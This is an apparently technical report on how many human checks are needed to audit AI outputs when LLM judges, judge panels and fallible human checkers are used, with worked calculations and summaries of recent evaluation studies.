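The correlation here applies separately among failures and among good outputs. Under these assumptions, a panel is still worth having, because three judges save about 106 human checks compared with one. Adding six more judges saves only another 46. Real panels can do worse, because their members differ in accuracy and an equal vote gives weak judges too much influence. The best single judge may then work as well as the panel, but identifying that judge also takes human checks.

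Li and colleagues found that the most accurate judges don't necessarily make the best panel. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with judges that made different mistakes. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, yet the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Finding these replacements required examples with human labels.

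A panel can't correct a mistake that all its members make. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All the models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), and all 18 models in a smaller group failed on the same 5 of 63 programming problems (7.9%). The mathematics rate was about two and a half times what the correlations between pairs of models predicted. So even a developer who has measured the correlation between every pair can underestimate how often the whole panel fails.

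The question format also affected how often all the models failed together. When Chen asked 79 science questions without answer options, every model failed on 10 of them. With options, at least one model got each question right, probably because someone in a large group of models will guess correctly. Multiple-choice studies may therefore hide some shared failures. But models that all fail a question may give different wrong answers, so one could still flag another's mistake.

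People therefore need to check some of the outputs that a panel passes unanimously. For severe failures, they need to check as many as they would with a single judge, unless the developer has other evidence about how often the whole panel misses such failures.

### Whether more capable models share more mistakes

Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that errors became more similar as accuracy rose, but newer evidence is mixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised judging models and found that their errors stayed correlated after a switch to each company's more capable models. In contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that leading models made quite different mistakes. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and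 Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense, found that failures overlapped most among weaker models and that Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the rest. But it measured overlap as the number of questions both models failed divided by the number at least one failed, which is higher for weak models even when errors are independent. Two independent models that each fail half the time would score 33%, and two that each fail a tenth of the time would score 5%.

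Mistakes in the answer key could mislead in the opposite direction, making better models seem to share more mistakes when they are agreeing on the right answer. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, and good models answer those questions correctly but are marked wrong. These questions make up 10% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 80%, but 40% of those of a model that scores 95%.

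Even if the correlation does rise, better models can share fewer mistakes in total, because each makes fewer. Suppose the judge and the model have the same error rate on yes/no questions, and the judge again flags answers that differ from its own:

| Error rate of each | Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Catch rate | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 56% | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 1.7% | 67% | 0.30 |
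| 5% | 0.6 | 3.1% | 38% | 0.17 |

From the first row to the last, the correlation doubles but shared mistakes fall by almost two-thirds, so users see fewer undetected failures. But the judge catches a smaller share of the failures that remain, and K is almost unchanged, so the judge replaces about the same fraction of human checks as before.

Gorbett and colleagues' comparison of probes with written answers shows the same two effects in real data. The probes were more accurate, and pairs of probes both accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of written answers with the same overall rate of "true" answers. The correlation between errors was no lower, at 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for written answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from the product of the error rates, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The comparison used different ways of reading the same models, so it doesn't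 establish how the correlation changes from one generation of models to the next.

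## Hard tasks on which the human checkers are slow or wrong

Every calculation so far has treated a human verdict as the truth. Suppose instead that people are wrong 5% of the time, whether the output is good or bad, and that a model fails on 1% of its outputs. If e is the people's error rate, the failure rate that an audit reports will on average be

θ(1 − e) + (1 − θ)e

which here is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.9%. Checking more outputs doesn't bring this any closer to 1%. With 400 checks the 95% interval runs from about 3.6% to 8.2%, and with 10,000 it runs from 5.4% to 6.4%, so the larger audit is only more certain of the wrong answer.

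In the running example, the same checkers would report a failure rate of 14%. The judge's raw score is 13.5% and the true rate is 10%. Double sampling and PPI pull the judge's score towards the rate the checkers report, so here they would make it slightly less accurate.

Human mistakes also make a good judge look worse than it is. People would disagree with a perfect judge on 5% of outputs, so it would seem to be wrong that often. Its K, measured against their verdicts, would be 0.61 in the running case and only 0.14 for a model that fails 1% of the time. An auditor who trusted the 0.14 figure would plan for 86% as many checks as they would need without a judge.

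For rare and severe failures, false alarms and missed failures both matter. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 30,000 checks would produce about 1,500 false alarms, while a model at a limit of 1 in 10,000 would produce three real failures. Someone would have to recheck every flagged output. If people recognise only 80% of severe failures, 30,000 checks that find none support a limit of about 1 in 8,000. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 would then take about 37,500 such checks.

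### Asking more than one person

If three people check each output independently and the majority decides, the verdict is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. If each person has a 5% error rate, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, of the time. For the model that fails 1% of the time, the audit's measured failure rate then falls from 5.9% to 1.7%, but the audit needs three times as many human checks.

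This gain depends on people making different mistakes. If some outputs are harder than others, people's mistakes fall on the same outputs, and a vote removes fewer of them. In each row below, people are wrong 5% of the time overall:

| Where people make mistakes | Error rate after a majority vote of three | Reported failure rate (truth: 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| On any output, equally often | 0.7% | 1.7% |
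| On a fifth of outputs, a quarter of the time | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| On a tenth of outputs, half the time | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| On a twentieth of outputs, every time | 5.0% | 5.9% |

In the third row, people don't influence each other at all, but the vote is still useless because each person is right only half the time, and a majority vote of three such people is no more accurate than one person's answer.

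An auditor can get the same result as a majority vote of three checkers with fewer than three verdicts per output. Two people check each output, and a third decides only when they disagree. In the first row they disagree on 9.5% of outputs, so this takes about 2.1 verdicts per output. When failures are rare, nearly all the error comes from false alarms, so it's enough to re-check the outputs that the first person marked as failures. A second person checks each of those, and a third decides if they disagree. This takes 1.1 verdicts per output and gives a reported failure rate of 1.4%, but it doesn't catch the 5% of real failures that the first person missed.

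An analyst can also use duplicate checks to estimate e and correct the reported rate, as the Rogan–Gladen correction does for a judge. Two people who make independent mistakes disagree on 2e(1 − e) of outputs, so 9.5% disagreement implies an error rate of 5%, and the corrected failure rate is (0.059 − 0.05)/0.90, or 1%. But if the estimate of e is half a percentage point too high or too low, the corrected rate becomes 0.4% or 1.5%, and measuring e to within half a point takes about 4,100 outputs checked twice. The correction also fails when people tend to make the same mistakes. In the third row of the table, they disagree on only 5% of outputs, and the correction gives 3.5%. In the last row they never disagree, so the estimate of e is zero and the correction leaves the reported rate unchanged.

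### Slow checks, wrong checks and real disagreement

A task can be hard because each check takes a long time, because people get the answer wrong, or because there is no single right answer. Auditors need to know which reason applies, since only wrong answers create the floor described above.

Slow checks lengthen an audit but don't change how many checks it needs. The 383 random checks in the running example take 64 hours at ten minutes each. Some of the agent transcripts that METR had to review ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, so 383 checks of that length would take one reader about ten years of full-time work.

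Judging proposals for AI safety research, which Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied in *TASTE*, is hard in all of these ways. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 short proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. For each proposal, four of them scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Each researcher spent about six minutes per proposal on scoring and four on discussion. This comes to about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each of the 92 comparisons in the final benchmark.

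Researchers didn't reach reliable verdicts after six minutes alone with a proposal. Before discussion, when two researchers from different discussion pairs each had a preference between two proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. If one proposal really is better and each researcher independently picks it with probability a, they agree a² + (1 − a)² of the time, so 53% agreement means each is right about 62% of the time.

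Even experienced professionals disagree when the task is more concrete. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the researcher and the five software engineers must have disagreed about at least 49 of the 286 suspicious tasks, or 17%. The benchmark, whose tests are supposed to supply the right answers, was also wrong on more than a quarter of its tasks by either count.

Some of the disagreement in TASTE was not a matter of error. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model, Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

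| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer its prompt | 5% |
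| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text and missing background knowledge account for about a third of the disagreements, and more time or a better-informed reader could resolve many of these. Disagreements about how well a technique will generalise can be settled only by running the experiment. Those about how much novelty should count may have no right answer.

"The failure rate" needs a new definition on tasks where reasonable experts differ. Kim states the usual assumption that human ratings are the gold standard for some well-defined quality. Kim also cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.17 could mean that the model is a poor judge or that experts also disagree with each other about that dimension, and we can only tell which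 by getting ratings from a second expert.

One reasonable definition of the failure rate is the average share of experts who would fail an output. Under that definition, majority voting gives the wrong rate. If 40% of experts would fail each of 100 outputs, the failure rate is 40%, but a majority vote of three experts would fail only about 35 of the outputs, and a vote of a very large panel would fail none. AI judges are poor substitutes for people in measuring this kind of disagreement. On three language tasks, Li and colleagues found that the spread of answers from 32 AI judges matched the spread of human labels only about as well as two to four randomly chosen human labels per item would.

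### How well models judge research proposals

Baig and colleagues built a benchmark from these noisy scores by keeping only comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals in full, agreement was 83%.

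The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points, so even 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. The other models were at or near chance, even Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models at the time on general tests of AI agents.

The gap between 60% and 77% is hard to interpret, partly because the researchers had each discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models judged alone. Before discussion, strongly confident researchers agreed with others only 59% of the time on pairs with the same score gap but from different prompts. The labels are also imperfect. By the formula above, 77% agreement corresponds to 87% accuracy, so a judge that was always right would match only about 87% of the labels. One researcher supplied about 40% of them, so a model may score lower for not sharing that person's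 taste.

Part of the models' difficulty seems to be that they focus on how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it, even though they and the researchers were both instructed not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

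On evenly split pairs, a judge that agrees with people 60% of the time would save almost no human work. Its K is about 0.04, so people would still have to make at least 96% of the comparisons.

### More time, discussion and adjudication

TASTE provides some evidence that discussion improves human verdicts but averaging scores doesn't. Strongly confident researchers agreed with outsiders 59% of the time before discussion and 68% after it. When Baig and colleagues averaged each researcher's score with the discussion partner's, agreement was 57%. Discussion lets one person point out a sentence that the other misread, which averaging can't do.

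But discussion helped only where it left someone strongly confident. Agreement with outsiders fell from 53% to 49% over all comparisons, and from 49% to 42% for medium confidence. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty, since the 68% comes from only 58 preference pairs. If the improvement is real, it corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 62% for a typical solo verdict to 80%. Matching that by majority vote would take about 11 independent solo verdicts.

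An auditor can't use all of this improvement. Strongly confident verdicts after discussion made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. A benchmark can drop the rest, but an audit that did so would give a precise failure rate only for easy outputs, and the outputs that people are unsure about may fail more often. It would be better to send unsure verdicts to a second person or a specialist.

Baig and colleagues didn't vary the time reviewers had, so it is harder to say how much more time would help. In a separate exercise, the proposals were about twice as long and there was no discussion or confidence rating. Agreement was around 50%, and Baig and colleagues concluded that the reviewers had needed both more time and a discussion. They also recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow fields, because many disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques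 behave.

### Checking with the help of an AI model

Showing the person the judge's verdict and reasons can save hours on a long transcript, and a pointer to the suspicious passage may help them find a failure they would have missed. But they may also accept the verdict without really checking it, in which case the judge's mistakes are recorded as correct answers.

Suppose the people in the running case are always right when they decide for themselves, but simply adopt the judge's verdict on some share of outputs:

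| Share of verdicts adopted from the judge | Reported failure rate | Judge's apparent error rate | Apparent K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 5.5% | 0.56 |
| A quarter | 10.9% | 4.1% | 0.66 |
| Half | 11.8% | 2.8% | 0.77 |
| All | 13.5% | 0% | 1.00 |

As the human checkers defer more to the judge, the audit gets worse but looks better. The judge seems more accurate, the formulas give a smaller number of required human checks, and the estimate moves towards the judge's raw score. The auditor can't detect this from the data and so needs some checks by people who haven't seen the judge's verdict.

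The judge's reasons can mislead even a person who reads them carefully. Baig and colleagues had five models judge which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' judgements of importance correlated strongly with their own overall choices (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). A reviewer who read one of these models' arguments about importance would therefore get a fluent defence of a choice that the researchers often disagreed with. The models' judgements of novelty correlated better with the researchers' labels (0.36 to 0.51) but had little to do with the models' overall choices. This suggests asking an assistant narrow questions, such as whether similar work already exists, and leaving the overall choice to the person.

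A safer arrangement uses the judge as a second checker. A person records a verdict first, and if the judge disagrees, another person decides without knowing which verdict was the judge's. With the model that fails 1% of the time, people who are wrong 5% of the time, and the judge from the running example, the audit's estimate of the failure rate is 1.7% if all mistakes are independent. That is the same as with three people per output, but it takes only 1.1 human verdicts per output. A failure still goes uncaught if both the first person and the judge miss it. The arrangement also makes the judge's false-alarm rate look slightly lower than it is, 4.5% instead of 5%, so auditors should measure the judge's error rates on outputs that people checked without it.

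### Tasks with answers that a computer can verify

Some hard tasks need no human verdict on each output, because a program can measure whether the output worked. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgement this way on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Models scored higher the less computing they needed to reach a given result. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient (interval 1.15 to 4.37) as the best attempt by a human expert on each task.

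This doesn't contradict TASTE, which tests whether a model can identify which problem is worth working on, whereas TasteVal fixes the problem in advance. TasteVal does show how much easier the human checkers' work becomes when results are measurable, because nobody has to agree on which experiment looked more promising. But measuring the results takes compute, with each run allowed up to 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

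People then review tasks instead of outputs. For the 70 tasks in the first science version of Terminal-Bench, reviewers discuss each proposal and then confirm that the finished task is objectively verifiable and difficult enough. If developers ran 20 models ten times on every task, they would have 14,000 outputs that no person needed to judge. But a mistake in a task's test affects every model that attempts the task, as happened with the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, so these reviews deserve more care than a check on a single output.

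*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues for delegating safety problems with an easily verified numerical result to AI models, including models that people don't fully trust. One such problem is testing resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Many of the questions that oversight is meant to answer can't be reduced to a result like that. It is much harder to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, and people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

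### More outputs or more checkers per output

With a fixed number of human verdicts, an auditor can spread them over many outputs or concentrate them on fewer. More outputs reduce random error, and more checkers per output reduce the bias from human mistakes. With 864 verdicts in the running case, and people who are independently wrong 5% of the time, the errors in percentage points are:

| Checkers per output | Outputs checked | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
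|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 864 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 2, and a third if they disagree | 412 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 288 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 173 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

On these tasks, two checkers per output, with a third to break ties, are the best choice unless the auditor has only a few dozen verdicts. Random error is then so large that one checker per output does better. Five checkers per output beat a fixed three only with more than about 5,000 verdicts. If experts legitimately disagree and the auditor wants to estimate the average share who would fail an output, one checker per output is best at any budget, as long as the auditor assigns checkers to outputs at random.

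When comparing two models, it is also better to check more outputs than to check each one several times. If people make mistakes equally often on both models, their mistakes shrink the measured gap but don't reverse it. Telling a 10% failure rate from an 8% one, with the models tested on separate prompts, takes about 6,400 verdicts from people who are never wrong. If people are wrong 5% of the time, it takes about 11,000 verdicts with one checker per output, 14,700 with two and a tie-breaker, and 21,000 with three. Li and colleagues cite a related result by Dorner and Hardt, who found that, under certain assumptions about such comparisons, a large enough budget is better spent on labelling new items than on relabelling old ones.

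The comparison is misleading if one model's failures are harder for people to see. Suppose a second model fails 12% of the time, but its failures are subtler, so people catch only 60% of them, compared with 95% of the running model's. With one checker per output, the audit reports failure rates of 14% for the running model and 11.6% for the second, so the worse model appears better. Checking more outputs makes this ranking look more certain, and a majority vote of three checkers doesn't reverse it, because it raises the catch rate on the subtle failures only from 60% to 65%. The auditor would have to give some outputs a much slower, more expert check to find out that the ordinary checks were missing so many failures.

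## How the number and share of human checks change as models improve

Auditing a better model can take more human checks or fewer, depending on what the audit has to establish. As failures become rarer, measuring the failure rate to within a fixed number of percentage points takes fewer checks, but measuring it to within a fixed fraction of its value takes more, unless the judge improves much faster than the model. The share of outputs that people check also depends on how many outputs there are, so it can move in the opposite direction from the number of checks.

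The illustrative calculations below follow a model as its failure rate falls from 20% to 0.1%. They assume 95% confidence, correct human verdicts and, except in the discussion of costs, an unlimited number of judge verdicts.

### When only the evaluated model improves

Suppose the judge keeps its catch rate of 90% and its false-alarm rate of 5% while the model's failures become rarer. For a margin of ±20% of the failure rate, people need to make this many checks:

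| True failure rate | K | People alone | With the judge, random checks | With the judge, Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 384 | 125 | 104 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 864 | 383 | 234 |
| 5% | 0.41 | 1,825 | 1,079 | 494 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 9,508 | 8,273 | 2,574 |
| 0.1% | 0.015 | 95,944 | 94,509 | 25,979 |

As the failure rate falls from 20% to 1%, the number of human checks needed grows 25-fold without a judge and 66-fold with a judge and random checks. The increase is larger with a judge because the judge becomes less useful as the model improves. At a 20% failure rate, it catches 1,800 failures in 10,000 outputs and raises 400 false alarms. At 1%, it catches 90 failures and raises 495 false alarms, so most of its flags are wrong.

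Neyman allocation, which sends more checks to the group of outputs where the verdict is less certain, helps more as failures become rarer. It needs 17% fewer checks than random sampling at a 20% failure rate and 69% fewer at 1%. However, the figure of 2,574 checks is optimistic. About 1,525 of them fall on passed outputs, and a sample of that size would contain only 1.6 missed failures on average. One in five such samples would contain none.

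With an absolute margin of one percentage point, the same improvement in the model makes the audit smaller:

| True failure rate | People alone | With the judge, random checks | With the judge, Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,147 | 2,006 | 1,664 |
| 10% | 3,457 | 1,532 | 936 |
| 5% | 1,825 | 1,079 | 494 |
| 1% | 380 | 331 | 103 |

The judge becomes less useful here too, but the variance of the human verdicts falls faster than K does. However, the result is less informative, because a margin of one percentage point is as large as a 1% failure rate.

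The number of human checks in an audit for severe failures depends on the maximum failure rate the audit allows. Testing for a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks that find no severe failures. A model whose true rate is far below the limit is more likely to pass, but the audit needs just as many checks. That number rises only if developers lower the limit, as they might when models take on more important work.

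### When the judge improves in step with the model

Now suppose the judge's false-alarm rate falls in proportion to the model's failure rate, while its catch rate stays at 90%. About four in five of its flags are then right at every stage, and K stays near 0.7. For a margin of ±20% of the failure rate:

| True failure rate | False-alarm rate | K | Random checks | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
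| 20% | 5% | 0.67 | 125 | 104 |
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.69 | 268 | 185 |
| 5% | 1.25% | 0.70 | 552 | 322 |
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.70 | 2,824 | 1,255 |
| 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.70 | 28,378 | 10,524 |

The judge replaces about 70% of the human checks throughout, but the number still needed rises more than twentyfold between 20% and 1%, because an audit without a judge would also need far more checks.

To keep the number of human checks constant, 1 − K would have to shrink in proportion to the model's failure rate. For an accurate judge, 1 − K is roughly the judge's error rate divided by the model's failure rate, so the judge's error rate has to fall with the square of the model's failure rate. At a 20% failure rate, the judge in the table is wrong about 6% of outputs. For 125 random checks to be enough at a 1% failure rate, it could be wrong about only one output in 7,600, which means its error rate would have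 to fall about 450-fold while the model's failure rate fell twentyfold.

Reducing false alarms alone can't achieve this. If the catch rate were 90% and there were no false alarms, the audit would still need about 960 random checks at a 1% failure rate.

### When the judge improves and the model does not

Developers don't always audit their newest model. Dorner and colleagues point out that weaker models may stay in use because they are cheaper, and that efficient evaluation of those models is still valuable. For such a model the number of checks falls with each better judge. At a fixed failure rate of 10% and a margin of two points:

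| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | K | Random checks | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 0.24 | 656 | 532 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.56 | 383 | 234 |
| 95% | 2.5% | 0.74 | 222 | 121 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.94 | 51 | 25 |

The number of checks in the bottom row is too low for a new judge with no earlier evidence of its accuracy. A sample of 51 checks has a 75% chance of containing no mistakes by a judge as accurate as the one in that row, and finding none would show only that the judge errs on fewer than 5.7% of outputs. If a judge errs on fewer than 2% of outputs, its raw score is off by at most two points, whatever the mix of misses and false alarms. Showing that the error rate is below 2% takes 149 checks with no disagreements, so about 150 checks is a more realistic minimum for a two-point margin than 25 or 51.

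### What happens to the share

To estimate a model's failure rate, θ, to within ±20% of its value, people working without a judge need to check about 96/θ outputs. As a share of all N outputs, this is about 96/(θN), where θN is the number of failures the model has produced. The share therefore falls whenever the total number of failures rises, even if the failure rate is falling. For example, if a model fails on 10% of 10,000 outputs, it produces 1,000 failures, and people need to check 864 outputs, or 8.6%. If its successor fails on 1% of a million outputs, it produces 10,000 failures, and the number of checks rises to 9,508 while the share falls to 0.95%.

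If the judge doesn't improve, the number of random checks needed grows 66-fold as the model's failure rate falls from 20% to 1%, so the share of human checks falls only if volume grows more than 66-fold. If the judge improves in step with the model, the share falls once volume grows more than about 23-fold. With a fixed absolute margin, the number of checks falls, so the share falls even at constant volume.

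These shares assume that the judge scores everything the model produces. An auditor can instead choose how many outputs to have judged, and the cost-optimal rule then gives a different answer. Suppose a human check costs 500 times as much as a verdict, the analyst recalibrates the judge's scores at each stage, and people check outputs at random. For a margin of ±20%, the cheapest designs are:

| True failure rate | Human checks | Judge verdicts | Human share | Human share if the judge improves in step |
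|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 133 | 4,300 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 402 | 10,100 | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 1,119 | 20,800 | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 8,416 | 72,700 | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 95,030 | 261,800 | 36% | 2.9% |

The share rises in the fourth column because each verdict from an unchanged judge provides less and less information, so the auditor collects fewer verdicts per human check. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best ratio of expensive to cheap ratings can be as low as 0 or as high as 1. For a model that doesn't improve, better judges lower the share from 7.9% in the top row of the earlier table to 1.1% in the bottom row.

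Cheaper verdicts also lower the human share without saving much human work. At a 1% failure rate, a hundredfold fall in their price would cut the share from 11.6% to 1.2%, but would reduce the number of human checks only from 8,416 to about 8,290. A company that reports a falling human share may therefore have saved its reviewers almost no work.

### Judge accuracy across model generations

Researchers can measure how fast judges improve by giving successive models the same outputs to judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) did this with 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026. Newer judges did far better than older ones on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers, but barely better on MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences between two chatbot responses.

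Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If the judge and people each choose either response about half the time, kappa squared roughly equals K, the largest share of random checks that the judge could save. This approximation is rougher for MT-Bench, which allows ties.

| Judges (release dates) | JudgeBench accuracy | Checks saved | MT-Bench accuracy | Checks saved |
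|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) → GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 67% → 81% | 10% → 37% | 83% → 84% | 20% → 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) → 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 84% → 96% | 36% → 71% | 83% → 85% | 20% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) → 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% → 92% | 40% → 61% | 84% → 85% | 19% → 23% |

The JudgeBench results are strong evidence that judges can improve quickly on questions with right or wrong answers. The flat results on MT-Bench have at least two possible explanations. The newer judges may be no better at predicting preferences, or people may disagree so much that no judge could do much better. Either way, upgrading the judge saves few human checks for a developer who wants to know what people prefer.

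Smaller models show less progress. On JudgeBench, GPT-5.4-mini scored four points below GPT-4.1-mini, its predecessor from about a year earlier, though with 350 items that gap could be chance. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on four judging tasks. No release was significantly more accurate than the one before it on any task, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points. These releases were small steps within one series, so the result is consistent with the larger gains between models released about a year or more apart.

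Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, found a more erratic pattern. They kept the prompts fixed and asked successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. When they asked for the grade directly, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement with human grades on the 2019 queries from 56% to 36%. When they had the model grade the passage against a list of questions, the same replacement raised agreement from 39% to 45%.

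Exact agreement exaggerates the effect on human checks, though. A judge that becomes slightly stricter can miss the exact grade more often while still ranking passages in nearly the same order. With the direct prompt, the correlation between GPT mini's grades and the human ones fell only from 0.61 to 0.56, which lowers the possible saving in checks from about 37% to 31%. Across five versions of Gemini Flash, the possible saving rose only from 34% to 35%. The results suggest that small judges have changed little on this task. Yu and colleagues did not test any company's largest model, and their fixed prompts may suit older versions better.

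Even an upgrade that improves accuracy can invalidate an existing correction. When Yu and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with version 3.5, overall agreement rose, but the newer version misgraded 5.7% of the cases that the older one had graded correctly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that a version upgrade within one model family could shift scores by up to 13% of the scale.

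Recalibrating a judge takes few human checks compared with the audits in the earlier tables. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove. Developers can reuse the same essays for each upgrade, and rescoring 20 of them caught four of the study's five shifts. Recalibration therefore justifies keeping some human checks but not increasing their number.

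Over a longer period, judges also seem to have improved on tasks that aren't purely right or wrong. According to Dorner and colleagues, a 2018 study that used the automatic text metrics of the time gained only about 10% in data efficiency, which corresponds to a K of about 0.09. In later work with language models as judges, the gain rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%, so K was usually below a third and always below a half. The studies used different tasks, so they indicate the trend only roughly.

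### Whether stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

Tests on fixed outputs measure what a better judge can do, but the audited model changes too. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired 15 models as judges with the same 15 as answerers, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subjects, nearly all the judges rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the answerer was stronger.

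This seems to be because weak and strong models make different kinds of mistakes. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors, while strong models made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. Differences in the problems don't explain the result, because the comparison included only problems that every model had sometimes got wrong.

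A falling catch rate makes the audit larger than the first table suggests. If the catch rate drops from 90% to 50% by the time the model fails 1% of the time, the number of random checks rises only from 8,273 to 9,138, because the judge was already reducing that number only slightly. With Neyman allocation, however, the number of checks rises from 2,574 to 6,826, because the judge passes more of the failures.

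A stronger judge can partly make up for this loss. Zhou and colleagues found that judges that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers to them, with a correlation above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, however, the average of the judges' accuracy on correct and incorrect answers levelled off at around 65%. When a strong model had written the answers, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a filter than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may level off at a different accuracy.

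*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer judges on harder material. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, marking each step of 200 solutions to olympiad problems written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Weak judges passed almost every step. When judging whole solutions, GPT-4.1 had an average accuracy of 59%, counting correct and incorrect solutions equally, while GPT-5, released a few months later, had 90%. The catch rate therefore exceeded the false-alarm rate by 0.18 for GPT-4.1 and 0.79 for GPT-5. K can't be larger than that difference, so GPT-4.1 could save at most 18% of the human checks and GPT-5 at most 79%.

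Pandit and colleagues also had the three models judge their own solutions. For most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly, and the researchers conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. This is a weak test, because a judge that passed every step would score the same on both measures. But it is the relevant test for the factor-of-two limit, which applies only when the judge errs at least as often as the model fails. All three judges caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model, more easily than mistakes by the two stronger models, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues.

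Checking is easier than answering for some tasks but not all. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught models invented facts and found that the models could verify a fact more reliably than they could state it, but only within a certain range of exposure to that fact in training. Agents' work may be even harder to judge. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted errors in the work of research agents, and the best judge, GPT-5.3-codex, detected 54.5% of errors in tool use and 47.5% of errors in final reports. Judges were much worse at telling whether evidence supported a claim than whether a tool call was correctly structured.

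### Scores near the ceiling

As a model approaches a perfect score, more of its apparent failures come from the grading. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, measured how many. On four physics benchmarks, physicists reviewed all 250 questions on which graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol wrong:

| Benchmarks | Flawed question or reference answer | Grader rejected a correct answer | Model was wrong |
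|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench and PRISM-Physics (rule-based graders) | 39 | 88 | 3 |
| HLE-Physics and UGPhysics (graders that use an LLM) | 104 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 apparent failures, about 5%, were real. This is the pattern to expect from the first table when a model improves and its grader doesn't. The rule-based graders caused most of the errors, for example by rejecting an answer written in a different but equivalent form. On sound questions, only 3 of their 91 rejections were right.

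The graders that used an LLM did much better than the rule-based ones. On sound questions, 9 of their 16 rejections were right. But most of the apparent failures on those benchmarks came from flawed questions and reference answers, which no judge can correct by comparing answers with the key more carefully.

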